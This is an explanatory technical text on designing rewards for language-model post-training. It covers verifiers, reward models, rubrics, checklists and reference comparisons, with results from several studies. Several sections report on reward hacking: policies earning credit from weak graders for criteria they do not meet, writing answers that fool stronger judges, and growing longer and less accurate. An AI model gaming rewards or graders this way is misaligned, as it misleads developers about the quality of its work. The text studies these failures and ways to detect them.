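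GLM-5 was trained with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, science and code, and with a combination of rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models for general requests. Its developers say the conventional models give steadier scores and train efficiently, while the generative ones are harder to exploit. They also included answers written by human experts, because training only on model-written answers had tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

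For Step 3.5 Flash, rules check logic, code and explicit instructions, while a language model checks answers in science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, this model verifier produced scores 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker did. For open-ended prompts, a generative reward model estimates each answer's chance of beating a fixed reference answer, with a penalty for length. Answers with invented citations or overconfident claims get no reward.

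Scalar reward models are still in use. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with RLHF against a publicly available Skywork model, again with a length penalty. The developers found that training on unfiltered conversation prompts noticeably weakened other abilities, especially coding, much as DeepSeek had seen. The reward model scored all the answers in both cases, so choosing suitable prompts may matter as much as choosing the scorer.

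Some developers use both kinds of reward on the same task. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. A language-model judge and a rule supply rewards in a ratio of nine to one, and the developers say the rule helps prevent reward hacking. They put both rewards on a scale of 0 to 25 so that the one with the wider range would not dominate. Yin and colleagues divided their reward model's scores by 20 in the mixed runs for a similar reason.

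These reports show which arrangements developers kept. In most of them, the developers changed many things at once, so the reports are weak evidence that any one reward caused the result.

### A procedure for choosing

A developer can choose between a reward model and a verifier by asking four questions about the task. The table gives the answers for a mathematical proof, an explanation for a patient and a short story.

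| | Proof | Medical explanation | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a reference? | Yes, the statement to prove | For the facts, but not for the explanation | No |
| Can a rule recognise a good answer? | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language | No, only isolated details | No, only length or required elements |
| How much of the value does the rule cover? | Most of it | A little | Almost none |
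| What does a wrong reward cost? | The policy learns invalid arguments | Patients may come to harm | Stories become alike |
| Choice | Verifier | Reward model trained on experts' comparisons, plus a check on the facts | Reward model trained on writers' or readers' comparisons, in a short run |

The third question is the hardest to answer by inspection, but a small test helps. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps those the rule accepts, and asks people to compare them. If people have no consistent preference among the accepted answers, the rule covers most of what matters. If they strongly prefer some of them, training on the rule alone doesn't reward the policy for writing those answers over the others.

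The answer to the fourth question depends on the kind of error as well as the subject. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims in its subtitle that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. The experiments with randomly reversed rewards mostly support this, but the claim does not hold for errors that the policy can learn to reproduce.

For a proof, checking the final answer is useless because the prompt already states the conclusion, and any attempt can end with it. If the policy writes in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can test every step and will accept a valid proof even if it is new. The checker needs a formal statement of the problem but no reference proof. Somebody must confirm that the statement matches the problem, because the policy could otherwise earn full reward for proving something easier. If readers also need the proof to be clear, a reward model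 can rank the proofs that pass. No such checker exists for proofs in ordinary English, so the developer has to rely on a language model or experts to find the faulty step.

Suppose a patient asks why her doctor told her to stop taking ibuprofen after prescribing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A good answer explains that the combination can strain the kidneys and make the lisinopril less effective. A rule that checks for the word "kidneys" would also accept an answer saying that the kidneys are in no danger, and it could not measure whether the explanation would make sense to the patient or frighten her. The developer therefore needs a reward model, preferably one trained on comparisons by clinicians who had time to check each claim and by patients who can say what they understood.

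Because a confident mistake could do harm, a separate check should compare the answer's claims with a trusted reference. If the developer simply averages the check with the reward model's score, a false answer can still earn more than a correct one. Suppose the check counts for 20% of the reward and the reward model for 80%, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A polished but false answer that fails the check and gets 0.9 from the reward model earns 0.72, while a plain, correct answer that passes and gets 0.5 earns only 0.60. Setting the whole reward to zero when an answer fails the check, as was done for invented citations in Step 3.5 Flash, prevents this. A language model would have to do the checking, and policies have learned to fool such verifiers, so clinicians should keep reviewing samples as training continues.

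A rule can check almost nothing that readers value in a short story, so the developer needs a reward model. Many reward models, however, do little better than guessing on competent fiction. Before training, the developer should have writers or keen readers compare the policy's own stories, then check whether the reward model's scores match their judgments. If agreement is close to chance, reinforcement learning would mostly amplify the reward model's errors, and training the policy to imitate good human stories is safer.

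If the reward model agrees with readers, a short training run is worth trying. The main danger is that the stories will become too similar, not that the reward model will misjudge a single story, so the developer should give readers several stories written for the same prompt.

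## Rubrics, references and multiple choice: partial checks for open-ended tasks

An answer to the patient's question about ibuprofen is harder to check than a proof but easier than a short story. No program can recognise a good explanation, but a doctor could list in advance much of what one should contain. Several methods use such partial knowledge to make rewards for open-ended tasks easier to check. A developer can write criteria for each prompt, compare answers with a reference answer, or turn an existing comparison between answers into a multiple-choice question. People or language models still have to make judgements, but these are either narrower than deciding which answer is better or made before training starts.

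### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader, usually a language model, judges separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set the reward equal to the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

$$r(x,y)\;=\;\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this reward is the same as a verifier's.

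One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) as the full correction but recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the dataset's seven criteria for this question to three invented answers, using the weights from training: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

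| Criterion | Weight | 150 mEq, with the reason | 150 mEq, no explanation | All 780 mEq, with the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for a full correction | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

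The answer with the dangerous dose scores higher than the short, correct one because the calculation earns enough credit to make up for the wrong recommendation. The dataset's rubric also has a "pitfall" criterion about giving the full amount without mentioning the risks. If we phrase it as a fault to avoid and give it the training weight of 0.9, the rewards become 0.67, 0.49 and 0.33, which puts the answers in the right order. A rubric's ranking can therefore depend heavily on whether its writer anticipated a particular mistake.

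In this method, only the arithmetic that combines the grades is a fixed rule. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question, and GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's answers. Human judgement enters through the weights and through any reference answers that experts wrote. In a second version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so it also decides how much each criterion counts. This version did best overall.

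Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model's score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than when the same grader gave rewards without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than criteria written for each prompt. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts, helps separate the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

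| Information given to the grader | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Rubrics written by people did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer. Some details of the rubric mattered little. In another trial, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls, which penalise predicted mistakes, left it unchanged. The researchers suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write seldom penalise the ones that occur.

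The HealthBench gains may be overstated because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test answers in the main comparison. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would have earned high rewards and high test scores. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but does not have this problem.

Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended questions, did better than either alone. Other work used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions that a check of the final answer would accept.

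### Checklists and programs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines a language-model grader with programs that check explicit constraints, such as including a certain word. Its checklists cover 130,000 requests from real conversations. For each request, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model wrote weighted yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. These questions produced better policies than questions extracted from the request alone.

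The grader scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each question, and the researchers average 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program can test the requirement exactly, they average its result with the grader's. Each score can offset errors in the other. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one program gave full marks to an incoherent mixture of languages. The grader gave it 0 using the checklist, although the same language model had given it 100 without one.

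The researchers used the weighted totals to choose the better answer in each pair and kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one requirement. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on those pairs with DPO. For comparison, they labelled pairs with a Skywork reward model from 2024 and with the same grader without checklists. The table rounds scores to whole percentages. The first three benchmarks test whether answers follow explicit requirements, and the last two test general conversation, with adjustments for length or style.

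| Benchmark | Before training | Grader without checklist | Skywork reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77 | 75 | 76 | 79 |
| InFoBench | 78 | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| FollowBench | 71 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36 | 33 | 42 | 37 |
| Arena-Hard | 43 | 44 | 50 | 48 |

Only checklist labels improved results on every benchmark, but the reward model did better on both conversation tests. The paper's title is therefore true of following instructions but doubtful for open-ended conversation, where the instructions leave out much of what makes an answer good. Checklist scores were also less accurate than the reward model's in every comparable RewardBench category, including safety (71.4% against 93.0%). Accuracy on fixed answers was again a poor guide to how well the scores work in training.

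In early experiments with checklists, the policy still sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. Grading was also slow, taking 92 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about three hours for the training. Using five scores per question instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours, with some loss on difficult requirements.

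People can disagree about whether a story is suspenseful as easily as about whether it is good, so breaking a judgement of fiction into parts doesn't make it objective. In *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a generative reward model writes criteria for each prompt, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then chooses between two of the policy's answers. It learned from about 49,000 preference examples, so the taste behind those labels still determines the reward. The chosen answer gains 2 points and the other loses 2. Rules also penalise unsuitable lengths, and subtract 5 points from a long piece written without an outline or a short piece written with one. That penalty is larger than the 4-point difference between winning and losing, so the judgement of quality can never outweigh it.

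### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, tested how much of the improvement from rubric-based training is real. They distinguished two problems that raise the reward without improving the answers. The grader may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit things that matter.

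The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. For each subject, they ran training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Any difference between the panel's verdicts and the training grader's therefore comes from how they applied the rubrics.

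Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria the policy had just started earning credit for and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Grader | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
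| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

These are shares of the new credits, not of everything the policy earned. Still, a grader that agrees with the panel on more than four fifths of criteria can, late in training, give most of its new credit to answers that don't deserve it. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the score rose until about step 350 and then held steady. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader to about the same extent.

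The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on topic but did not make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each group's share was nearly the same for both graders. Splitting compound criteria into single claims should therefore help with either grader, though the study did not test this.

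Some of the rejections under the strong grader may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, the strong grader matched the experts about as closely as each panel member did. Panel mistakes don't as easily explain the rising trend under the weak grader, because the panel didn't change during training.

Better grading did not solve the second problem. After the medical run with the strong grader, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged using the rubrics. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

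Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics contain. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became 2.8 times as long. Rubric writers can easily list ten facts that belong in an answer but can't list every false statement that might appear with them.

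The judges without rubrics still had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers, so judges with other instructions might have preferred them less often. The link between inclusion criteria and lower quality is also a correlation, and the researchers have not yet tested whether adding more negative criteria would remove it. Each configuration had only one training run.

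Other experiments suggest that a better grader can hide the problem. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies exploited graders of every size that did not reason at length. Policies trained against graders that did reason at length learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality. They won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test, which an ordinary evaluation would have recorded as a success. Leaving out criteria may do less harm than rewarding the wrong thing. In another experiment, reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some lowered it only gradually.

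### Detecting the exploitation

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside grader. They give the policy the rubric $C$ along with the prompt and sample answers $o$. They then compare how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,C)}{\text{number of tokens in }o}\right]$$

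The result is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it. Answers written with the rubric are a useful target because they score well on it from the start. Before training, the panel judged that they met about three quarters of the medical criteria, more than the policy ever met without seeing the rubric.

Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, it levelled off or fell at about the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. But it can't reveal criteria missing from the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong grader, it kept improving while judges without the rubrics came to prefer the original model.

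*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds known biases into the grader, so that researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit them and test whether an automatic detector flags the exploitation.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

For many questions, an expert's answer exists but is too long or too loosely worded for a rule to match. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, studied exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. Only 45.4% of these questions had a single numerical answer or similar term that a rule could check, and even in school mathematics the share was only 60.3%.

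Their model verifier takes the question, the reference and the last step of the policy's answer, and outputs 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward can be this output or the probability the verifier assigns to "right", so an uncertain judgment gives partial credit. To reduce the compute needed, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 judgments from a 72-billion-parameter one. They collected these judgments while a policy was training, so the data included answers from different stages of its training.

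The researchers argue that these verdicts are reliable because the large verifier and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 across subjects. Models that agree can share mistakes, as Gehrmann's test of summaries showed, but this is less likely when they have a reference answer than when they judge an open question. A greater concern is that the same 72-billion-parameter model judged the trained policies, so if a policy had learned to fool it, the wrong answers would count as correct.

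Training with a cruder comparison can make the policy less accurate. When the researchers rewarded word overlap between the answer and the reference, the policy's accuracy in mathematics fell from 43.4% before training to 41.7%. Rewarding an answer only if it contained the reference text raised accuracy to 57.2%.

References in the mathematics test averaged 34 to 54 words, so a model verifier can work with answers that are not very short. However, it has to have a reference that can be used to determine whether an answer is right, and fiction has no such reference.

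### The likelihood of a reference

VeriFree and RLPR, two methods from 2025, need no separate verifier. The policy writes its reasoning $z$, and the reward is based on how probable it then finds the reference answer $a$:

$$r\;=\;\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$$

If the reasoning leads towards the reference answer, that reference becomes more probable and the reward rises. This works best when the reference is short and unique. If the policy gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reference has a probability of 0.35, but a 300-token one has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Averaging over the tokens prevents this drop, but the reward still falls whenever good reasoning leads to an equally good answer in different words.

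Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, note that the experiments with both methods used references of only about 10 words. Their own method is meant for long answers. A language model first lists the key points that a reference answer makes, then picks out a few keywords for each, which come to about 15% of the text. During training, a program looks for these keywords in the policy's answer and scores their order:

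$$r_{\text{content}}\;=\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{length of the longest shared sequence for point } m}{\text{length of the longer keyword list for point } m}$$

Suppose the reference has four keywords for one key point, in the order "ibuprofen", "kidneys", "lisinopril" and "blood pressure". An answer has "ibuprofen", "lisinopril" and "kidneys". The longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists has two keywords, and the longer list has four, so the point scores 0.5. If there are several references, the program uses the best match for each point.

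A second set of programs, also written by a language model, checks whether the answer resembles the reference in length, layout and other measurable aspects of style. The reward is the average of the content and style scores. No model judges the answers during training, and the checks make training take less than 1% more computation than it would with random rewards.

Models make all the judgements before scoring, when they write the references and decide which words matter. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both, so their policy was rewarded for covering the same content as GPT-4o-mini at a similar length. For the question about leaving a boring job, an answer about why the job is boring would get little credit if the reference recommended finding new work first. Using three references helps only if they take different approaches. Like any rule that looks for words, the program also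 can't check whether a sentence is true.

### Turning a comparison into a question

The multiple-choice method of Zhang and colleagues trains the policy directly on preference comparisons. The policy reads a prompt and two existing answers in random order, reasons about them, and puts "A" or "B" in a box. A rule gives it 1 if it picked the answer that the annotator preferred and 0 otherwise. Developers train generative reward models in a similar way, but here the model being trained is the policy itself. Learning to judge answers is meant to help the policy write them.

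The rule is exact, but it checks only whether the policy agrees with a label, so annotator bias remains, as it does in generative reward models. However, the policy can't raise this reward by writing a deceptive answer, because it only chooses between existing answers. A biased label may therefore do less damage here than in a reward model that scores the policy's own writing, although the paper does not test this.

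Training on multiple-choice questions alone made the policy's answers far too short. The researchers corrected this by adding an ordinary reward-model objective on a small set of prompts:

$$J(\theta)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(\text{choice})\big]\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big],\qquad \alpha=0.1$$

The first average covers about 20,000 multiple-choice questions, and the second covers about 1,000 open-ended prompts, 5% of the set used for the RLHF comparison. The method therefore still uses a reward model, but less.

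The researchers compared this with RLHF on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following, using the same number of training examples and the same computing budget.

| Starting model | RLHF prompts | RLHF average | Multiple-choice average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | General | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Same as the multiple-choice questions | 33.85 | 35.60 | +1.75 |
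| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | General | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | General | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

The paper reports a gain of 2.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model in its introduction but 2.30 in its results table. Much of this gain comes from one instruction-following test on which RLHF had lowered the model's score by 7 points. The 3.29-point gain comes from comparing runs with mostly different prompts, and Yin and colleagues found that prompts can matter more than the reward. With the same prompts, the gain was 1.75 points. Nearly half of the 3.29-point gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 28.8% to 39.4%.

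The method helped much less with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only one of the three models that had not been trained to reason at length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy needs strong reasoning before it can benefit. They also trained the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with DPO on the same comparisons, and it averaged only 33.77. Access to the labels therefore does not by itself explain the improvement. The method's answers were about as long as those from RLHF, so the improvement is unlikely to come from language-model judges favouring longer answers.

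### The methods compared

The table sets out what each method needs and where judgement remains. Only the likelihood methods were designed for short references.

| Method | What someone must supply | What a rule checks or computes | What still needs judgement | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Weighted criteria for each prompt | The weighted total | Whether the answer meets each criterion | Credit for criteria only partly met; longer, less accurate answers |
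| Checklist with programs | Yes-or-no requirements for each prompt | Requirements that a program can test | The remaining requirements | Little reward for qualities the user did not mention |
| Model verifier | A reference that settles correctness | Nothing, or only the format of the verdict | Whether the answer agrees with the reference | Answers that fool the verifier |
| Likelihood of the reference | A short reference with few alternatives | The probability of the reference | Whether the reference is right | Low reward for good answers in other words |
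| Key points from a reference | One or more long references | Keywords, their order, length and layout | Which points and words matter | Credit for false sentences with the right words |
| Multiple choice | Labelled comparisons | Whether the policy chose the preferred answer | Which answer is better, decided in advance | Annotator bias; very short answers |

Jiang and colleagues tested several of these rewards on the same 10,000 prompts, starting from Qwen models that had not been post-trained. The averages cover five benchmarks of conversation and instruction following.

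| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating ten times as many references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Likelihood of the reference (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Key points and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

With long references, the likelihood reward did little better than imitating the same references. The rubric and the reward model nearly tied, but the rubric's grader was GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in the study of reward hacking, and a stronger grader might have done better. The key-points method ranked first with both models. The paper calls the lead over imitation with ten times the data substantial, but it is only 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger.

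For the larger model, about four fifths of the lead over the reward model came from IFEval and FollowBench, the two benchmarks that test explicit requirements. The two rewards were much closer on the three conversation tests. Checklists also had their clearest advantage on benchmarks that test explicit requirements. Partial checks seem to help most when the user has stated what the answer must do, and much less when readers have to choose between two acceptable answers.
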